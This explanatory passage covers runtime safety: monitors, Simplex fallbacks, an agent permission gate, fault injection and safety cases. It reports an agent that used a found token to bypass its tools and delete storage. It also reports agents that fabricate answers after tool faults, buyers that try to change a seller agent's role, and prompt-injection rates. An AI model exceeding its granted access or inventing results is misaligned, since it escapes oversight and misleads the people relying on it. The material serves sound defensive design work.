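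Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network that takes in images and instructions. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe, compared with 19 when the alarm could stop the arm. In some of those 19, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm.

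To catch faults sooner, the team lowered the alarm threshold early in each run. This raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no fault-free run set off the alarm. With the ordinary threshold, 40 of the 180 runs were unsafe.

An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but harm may not be imminent. In another of their simulations, a change in the system invalidated the proof and set off the alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe.

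### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

An alarm must trigger a response. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. When necessary, a decision module switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Engineers can then update the complex controller without repeating the safety verification, an advantage that Hobbs and colleagues attribute to run-time protection in general.

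The switch to the trusted controller must happen while that controller can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states where this is possible "recoverable". The decision module checks the state only at intervals, so it must leave a margin for the largest change that could occur before the next check.

In the stopping example, the trusted controller brakes at 8 m/s², so a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 21.6 m to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second and the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the car could travel 1.5 m in that 0.1 s and the gap it needs could grow by 0.7 m. The module has to switch to the trusted controller at 23.8 m to allow for this. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at about 46 m, which would leave the complex controller much less room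 to operate.

Switching back also needs a margin. If the complex controller took over again as soon as the car was barely recoverable, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system that waits to switch back until the vehicle is well inside the recoverable region. The system also has several trusted controllers and permits an action if at least one of them could recover afterwards. A car might have one that brakes and another that steers onto the hard shoulder, which would leave the complex controller more freedom than if the car had only the braking one.

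The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. The decision module and the trusted controller must run correctly, and the protection fails if a sensor fault misleads both controllers.

### A gate for deletion requests

For an email or coding agent, there is usually no equation for the recoverable states. A gate relies instead on explicit permissions. It needs rules precise enough for ordinary code to evaluate outside the model, where neither a hidden instruction nor a bad summary can change them. A company like PocketOS might write this one:

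| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | The maintenance agent, while it is assigned to a staging task |
| Action | Delete |
| Object | A storage volume that only the staging system uses |
| Condition | A separate account holds a backup less than 24 hours old |
| Evidence | The hosting service's current list of volumes and the backup service's log |

Suppose the agent proposes deleting volume 17 and adds that it is an unused test volume.

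1. The gate's code converts the tool call into fields: the action is "delete" and the object is volume 17. It ignores the agent's explanation and refuses any call it can't convert.
2. It takes the agent's identity from the login session and the assignment from the company's task system. Both match the rule.
3. It looks up volume 17 in the hosting service's list and finds that the live system uses it too. The gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.
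4. The agent proposes deleting volume 18, which only staging uses. The latest backup is 30 hours old, so the gate blocks this call as well.
5. The agent requests a new backup, which another rule permits, and then repeats the deletion request. Everything now matches, and the gate sends the command to the hosting service.

The gate in *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can revise an action or refer it to a higher authority, as well as approve or block it. In step 4, such a gate could have ordered the backup itself.

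All of this works only if the agent has no other route to the storage. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that no request can bypass their gate if the machine accepts commands only from it. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that worked directly on the hosting service's interface, so a gate around its usual tools might not have stopped it. The gate should therefore hold the credentials, and the agent should have no access to them.

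### A permitted action based on false evidence

If somebody has mislabelled volume 18 and the live system depends on it, the gate still approves the deletion, because the agent, the action, the listed object and the backup all satisfy the rule. The gate's code works correctly, but the label it relies on is false. Grigorev's accident was similar, in that the command deleted what its file listed and the mistake was about what the file described.

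The gate could reduce this risk by checking whether any live service has used the volume in the past week before approving a deletion. A volume's recent use is less likely to mislead than its name, though the check could still miss a program that reads the volume once a month.

Gates can also misclassify messages. Shi and colleagues' basic privacy check blocks messages that contain terms such as "password" or "credit card". They acknowledge that it can reject a message that warns against sharing a password. The check also has no rule against promising to disclose private details later.

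### How gates and monitors performed in tests

Shi and colleagues tested their gate in simulated price negotiations between a selling agent and 50 difficult buyers. Some buyers made extremely low offers, while others tried to extract private information or change the seller's role. Any price the seller accepted had to be between 90 and the buyer's limit of 120. When the gate rejected a proposal, ordinary code repaired it, for example by raising a price of 80 to 90, and the gate checked it again.

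The table gives results for the Qwen-plus model. A valid deal is an agreement reached without any violation.

| Protection | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Gate for the minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Full gate that blocks | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Full gate that blocks and repairs | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

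Putting the rules in the prompt had no visible benefit. Blocking alone stopped the violations and raised the share of valid deals from 6% to 60%, but the other 40% of negotiations ended without a deal. Adding repairs raised the share to 94% and made the negotiations much shorter. With GPT-5.4-mini, the full gate raised the number of valid deals from 6 to 48 out of 50.

The zeros are limited evidence of safety because the evaluation counted violations of the same checks that the gate enforced. In a separate experiment, a language model judged violations under a wider definition, and the seller had deliberately weak instructions. With the basic checks alone, 57.0% of negotiations with hostile buyers contained a violation. The system then proposed 26 new rules based on past failures and kept three after testing. These three, all about privacy, reduced the figure to 31.1%.

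Adding a rule from each of the 26 candidates lowered it only slightly more, to 28.9%, and blocked safe steps in 6 of 45 harmless negotiations, whereas the three tested rules blocked none. That difference could be due to chance, but it supports testing a rule before adding it. Gates probably work best on narrow rules about recorded facts. In a simulated shop, a rule against reordering a product while an order from the same supplier was outstanding stopped all 12 duplicate orders and allowed all 12 normal ones.

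Qin and colleagues (April 2026) studied both a gate and a monitor. In 1,000 trials with a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, the gate blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised requests and none of the 493 legitimate ones. The researchers attribute the lack of false rejections partly to the simulation, where the line between permitted and forbidden was unusually clear.

The monitor, which watched for problems after an action had started, missed 38.7% of violations. It detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. These figures mostly reflect the study's settings rather than the quality of the monitor. The researchers set the chance of detection at between 30% and 90%, depending on the environment, with an average of 60%. The check for nearby people was active in only one of the four environments. A 90% chance of detection in a quarter of the trials gives an overall rate of 22.5%,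 close to the reported 24.8%.

The study therefore provides little evidence of how well a real monitor would detect people. It does show how a configuration choice can switch off a vital check. The check is vital because a person may walk into a space the designers expected to be empty.

Raising the detection setting from 0 to 1 in every environment increased the share of violations detected from 0% to 96.4%. These figures favor the highest setting because they count only detections. The study did not report the false alarm rate, which often determines whether a monitor is usable in practice.

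### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots makes 1,000,000 movements, and one in 10,000 involves a dangerous fault. A monitor detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal movements.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal movement | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

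Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor is right about 99% of the time. Making it detect every fault would add only five real alarms and leave the 9,999 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more faults than normal operation does. In a test where half of the movements were faulty, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. About half of the requests in Qin and colleagues' trials were unauthorised, and a fin jammed in about a third of Ruchkin and colleagues' underwater runs. An alarm in either test was therefore much more likely to be real than it would be in normal operation.

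If the fleet makes 20,000 movements a day, its staff receive about 200 false alarms and two real ones. At two minutes each, the alarms take almost seven hours a day, and a person who has dismissed 100 in a row may well dismiss the next without looking. Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates to agree would leave about 100 false alarms in the million movements, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two checks together would miss about 10 faults instead of 5. A robot could slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the second check agrees. False alarms would then cause less disruption, and the robot would still respond to faults that only one check detects.

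False alarms also add up across runs. Cao and colleagues' limit applies to a single run, so at 5% per run, a robot could average five false alarms in 100 healthy runs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, engineers can limit the chance in each run to 0.05%. The score then has to reach 2,000 instead of 20 to trigger an alarm. If the score grows by 10% per step, that takes 80 steps instead of 32. In the fastest failures, the robot arm would have left its workspace long before then.

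### Failing open or closed

The monitor or gate may crash, lose its connection or respond too slowly. A common way to detect this is a watchdog, a timer that the monitor must reset after each completed check. If the timer runs out, the system treats the monitor as failed. The system can then fail closed, blocking the agent's actions, or fail open, letting the agent continue without the check.

Failing closed makes sense when a delay would do much less harm than a wrong action. Deleting a storage volume, for example, can usually wait a day. Failing open would also let attackers get past the gate simply by overloading it. Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps retrying a blocked request could get it through when the gate next times out. Qin and colleagues' system fails closed by default, though they warn that this can itself cause failures when time is short.

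The case for failing open is that blocking can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Boeing's revised MCAS, for example, switches itself off when its two sensors disagree and leaves the pilots in control.

Monitors may also fail more often than the systems they check. Suppose a car's brake monitor crashes once in 1,000 hours of driving, while the brakes develop a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours. If the monitor crashes and the car continues for six minutes to reach a safe parking place, the chance of a brake fault in that time is one in a million. That is probably a much smaller risk than stopping in traffic. But this estimate assumes that the two failures are independent. An electrical fault that disabled the monitor may soon disable the brakes as well.

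Designers can make different choices for different actions. While its gate is down, an office agent could still read most documents and write drafts, but not send payments or delete anything. A car could hand over to its trusted controller, slow down and park within a fixed time. Someone also has to be able to repair or replace a failed gate quickly, because a team that can't work for an afternoon may decide to remove the gate.

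## Testing a policy by injecting failures

Waiting for real failures would be slow and dangerous, so engineers test gates, monitors and fallbacks by causing failures on purpose, which is called fault injection. The tester picks a stage of the control cycle, corrupts its output in a controlled way, lets the rest of the cycle run as usual and records whether the safety policy still holds.

To test interpretation, for example, a simulator can delete a pedestrian from the car's list of objects while leaving the pedestrian on the road. The planner then acts on the false list, and the simulator shows what happens in the true state. STPA lists unsafe commands and their causes, which makes it a good source of faults to inject.

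The tester also needs a matching run without the fault, because some safety violations would have happened anyway, as *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that makes this comparison for software agents. The program holds every tool response constant except one, so any difference between the two runs should come from that response. After changing the agent, a developer can repeat the same fault to see whether the change worked.

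### A test plan for the stopping car

Suppose the car from the stopping example has a shield with a five-metre margin, so it commands full braking when the estimated gap falls to 26.6 m. The tester injects one fault at each stage as the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s. The stopping formula predicts these results:

| Stage | Injected fault | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Range readings are 0.2 s late and 2 m too long | Stops just in time |
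| Interpretation | The software labels the obstacle as moving away at 10 m/s | Hits it at 4.5 m/s |
| Decision | The shield issues its braking command one second late | Hits it at 12.6 m/s |
| Action | The brakes deliver half the commanded force | Hits it at 8.5 m/s |

Running the tests is still worthwhile because the real software may do things the formula leaves out, such as rejecting late readings.

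Researchers have injected faults of all these kinds. *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data and shifts the sensors' apparent positions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts high-level commands, for instance by making a car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. For software agents, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a tool an argument with the right format but the wrong value.

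To pass, the car must stop short of the obstacle in every faulted run and complete the fault-free run without stopping needlessly. The fault-free run is needed because a car that never moved would pass every faulted run. If a fallback takes over, the run should continue until the fallback has brought the car to a safe state. The tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect, because otherwise a pass is not evidence that the policy can handle it.

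Task completion is a poor measure of safety. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers replayed a two-bit memory fault in the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The success rate of prompt-injection attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent's task success went from 56% to 58%, so a test that measured only task completion would have passed the damaged model. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a security failure, and random faults made almost no difference on average.

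### False perception at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a street on which five other vehicles had right of way. They ran 8,695 crossings without injected faults and 9,661 in which they could corrupt the information passing from perception to the controller. The table compares the odds of a collision with those in the fault-free runs.

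| Injected fault | Odds of collision, relative to no fault |
|---|---|
| The car fails to detect a vehicle | 5.20 |
| The car cannot see part of the scene | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| The car detects a vehicle that is not there | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (could be chance) |
| All faults together | 3.09 |

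A little over 1% of fault-free crossings ended in a collision, so the overall figure means a rise to about 4%.

These averages combine very different results. A delay of 0.29 s had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left had no clear effect, probably because of the junction's layout and the direction of traffic. Testing only leftward rotations would have suggested that the car tolerated a badly misaligned camera.

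The averages also understate the effect of an active fault. In about half of the runs counted as faulted, a single random draw at the start determined whether the fault was activated. The probability of activation ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so roughly four in five of those runs contained no fault.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the car passed 1.60 m closer to other vehicles, on average, in the faulted runs. This result is harder to trust than the collision figures. The reduction in distance was 1.62 m at a fault probability of 1% and 1.77 m at 50%, although far fewer runs contained a fault at 1%, so something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The odds of a collision rose with the fault probability, from close to normal at 5% to 8.5 times normal at 50%. But the study used one junction and a simplified controller, so its ratios don't apply directly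 to real cars.

### Testing the protection itself

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares safety mechanisms by injecting faults into OpenPilot, a system that steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. In simulated motorway driving, the faults falsified OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 m.

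Without any safety mechanism, every run ended in an accident. Automatic emergency braking prevented all of these accidents when it had an independent sensor, but only 19% when it used the falsified distance. This difference directly measures common-cause failure, which testing the braking system alone would not have revealed.

Extra protection could also make things worse. When Chen and colleagues corrupted both the distance and the steering, a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and limits on the controller's commands lowered that figure to between 50% and 52%. They explain that emergency braking overrode the driver, even when the danger was that the car would leave its lane.

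In one of the six scenarios, the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop, and OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs even without an injected fault. Some of the accidents in the faulted runs would therefore have happened anyway.

### Tool errors in software agents

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four language-model agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. They compared each final answer with the correct one. The agents answered correctly in 46% of the 2,100 runs with an injected fault, admitted failure or gave no result in 37%, and stated something false or unsupported in 17%.

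The type of fault made a large difference:

| Injected fault | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool returns garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| The tool times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| The system denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Denied permission reduces task completion the most, but partial data is worse for safety because a person or another program may act on the agent's false answer. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

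Kaynar and colleagues injected faults at the same point in the same tasks and changed only what the tool returned, to check that the content of the tool's response was responsible for the agents' false answers. Agents gave false answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

A monitor that checked answers against the tools' outputs reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor began reviewing the agent's steps only after an error message, and partial data produces none. Telling the agents never to invent values didn't help with partial data, because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

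Testers also have to choose a realistic mix of faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected failures in the proportions they found in 57,240 discussion threads about public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Over 1,350 runs, including fault-free ones for comparison, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were active. Of the two models tested, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its score with faults active than the one with 20 billion.

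About 91% of the injected faults were permanent. This mix is probably harsher than everyday use, because people are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than one that fails once. However, no fault took effect in 55 of the 450 runs that were meant to have one, partly because some agents never called a tool. Without those runs, the score falls by 67% instead of 60%.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault with a false confirmation, in which an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking but leaves it as it was. An agent can discover this by reading the booking again. In 44 of 1,191 runs with this and three other faults, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. Only 17 of those 44 runs produced the evidence before the agent first used the information.

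All 44 runs count as failures if the policy forbids acting on false information, but they need different fixes. In 17 of them, the agent had the evidence and didn't use it properly. In the other 27, a rule requiring the agent to read the booking back before telling the customer anything could have helped.

### Why rare faults can seem unimportant

Fault injection shows what happens once a fault has occurred. The total risk also depends on how often the fault occurs, which testers have to estimate separately. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a mathematical model of a car that drives between and through junctions. The car switches between fast and slow driving and sometimes has to brake for a hazard, at rates mostly estimated from recordings of human drivers. At each hazard, its perception may briefly overlook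 the danger, or its "driving policy" (the planning software together with its safety monitors) may respond badly.

When only perception could fail, missing one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.001. When only the driving policy could fail, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that probability was 0.012. Popov and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 12. The comparison also can't show that one component is inherently more dangerous, because the perception failure rate is per hazard and the policy failure rate is per hour.

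In a later set of experiments, both could fail, and the driving policy's failure rate after timely detection almost entirely determined the result. A simple approximation shows why:

accident rate ≈ P(detected in time) × rate if detected in time + P(overlooked) × rate if detected late

In one of these experiments, the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000. The accident rate was 10⁻⁵ per hour after timely detection and 10⁻³ after late detection. Timely detection therefore contributes about 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate and late detection 10⁻⁷, only 1% as much, so perception failures could hardly have affected the result.

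If perception overlooked one hazard in 100 instead, overlooked hazards would contribute about as much as the rest. At one in 20, they would contribute about five times as much. Popov and colleagues call their assumed perception failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 "likely very optimistic".

The result also depends on how dangerous it is to detect a hazard late. If that accident rate were 0.1 per hour instead of 0.001, the two terms would be equal even with one overlooked hazard in 10,000. In these experiments, the model also excludes any accident before perception recovers from overlooking the hazard, which takes 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average. In Tempe, Uber's software took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger after first detecting the woman. Fog could affect both quantities by making the car overlook more hazards and leaving it less room when it detects them.

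Popov and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for the parameters they chose. Designers can use the model to find which parameters matter most, then measure them. But the result justifies spending less on perception only if designers have shown that their own system overlooks hazards as rarely as the model assumes.

### What clean runs can prove

Suppose a car passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

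p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 3,000 runs and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the car fails no more than about once in 1,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. One failure in those runs would raise this limit to about one in 630.

Serious accidents have to be far rarer than that. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention a possible target for driverless cars of around one death in 10 million hours. Supporting that target with failure-free test driving alone would take 30 million hours, or about three and a half years for 1,000 cars driving nonstop. They add that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%.

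Even these limits apply only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the car will meet. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 clean runs took place in fog. Those 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% in fog. If the company moves the cars to a city where 20% of trips are foggy, up to 1.9% of all trips could fail in fog, about 19 times the original limit.

A software update can make earlier test runs irrelevant because the system has changed. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times in a simulator that always produces the same result counts as one test. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so testing an agent on 3,000 harmless emails reveals very little about whether it will resist a malicious one.

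Fault-injection results apply only to the faults tested. If a car passes 3,000 runs with late range readings, the result covers the delays the tester tried, but not longer delays or other faults such as weak brakes.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case explains why results like these are evidence that a system is safe. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one in eight stages, from defining where the system will operate to verifying the finished design.

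The argument begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers divide this into one claim for the conditions they designed the system for and another for all other conditions. Within the intended conditions, they have to identify the hazardous scenarios, specify how the system should behave to stay safe in each one, and turn that behaviour into requirements for each level of the design. At each level, they also have to show that they have managed the failures that could cause harm, and fault injection can provide evidence of this.

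For the stopping car, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car stops short of stationary obstacles | Stopping calculations and fault-free runs |
| It still does so when range readings are up to 0.2 s late | 3,000 clean runs with injected delays |
| The injected delays resemble real ones | Timing records from cars on the road |
| The car stays safe if a delay exceeds 0.2 s | Runs in which a monitor triggers the fallback |

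Without the third claim, the 3,000 runs would show only that the car is safe in a simulator. Hawkins and colleagues mark the points in the argument where developers must justify their confidence in this way. But they don't define "sufficiently safe" and assume that someone has already settled on an acceptable definition.

A common objection is that a safety case covers only the failures its writers thought of, so a team can test every fault on its list and still miss a fatal one. Cruise, for example, had not planned for a pedestrian trapped under a car whose software had misclassified the collision. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that even the best hazard analysis methods can be imperfect.

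SACE partly answers the objection by requiring developers to argue that their list of hazardous scenarios is sufficient and to plan for operation outside the intended conditions. Testers can also inject effects instead of causes. If Nascimento and colleagues' simulator removes a vehicle from the car's perception, the result applies whether the cause is a dirty lens, a software bug or something nobody has imagined. However, testers could still miss an entirely new kind of effect.

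Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, once a system is in use after testing, a record without failures supports a stronger prediction if developers have good independent reasons to believe the system contains no serious faults. They calculate that with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A company could therefore start with a few vehicles, investigate every failure and near miss, correct the causes, and expand only as its experience grows. This limits how much harm an unknown fault can do before someone finds it, but the first users still face a higher risk than later ones.

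The reply has two weaknesses. SACE covers only the work before deployment, so a company needs a separate process for monitoring and correcting the system afterwards. The prior confidence is also hard to justify for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer simpler guards, such as shields, but a guard may itself need a learned component, such as a neural network to detect pedestrians.
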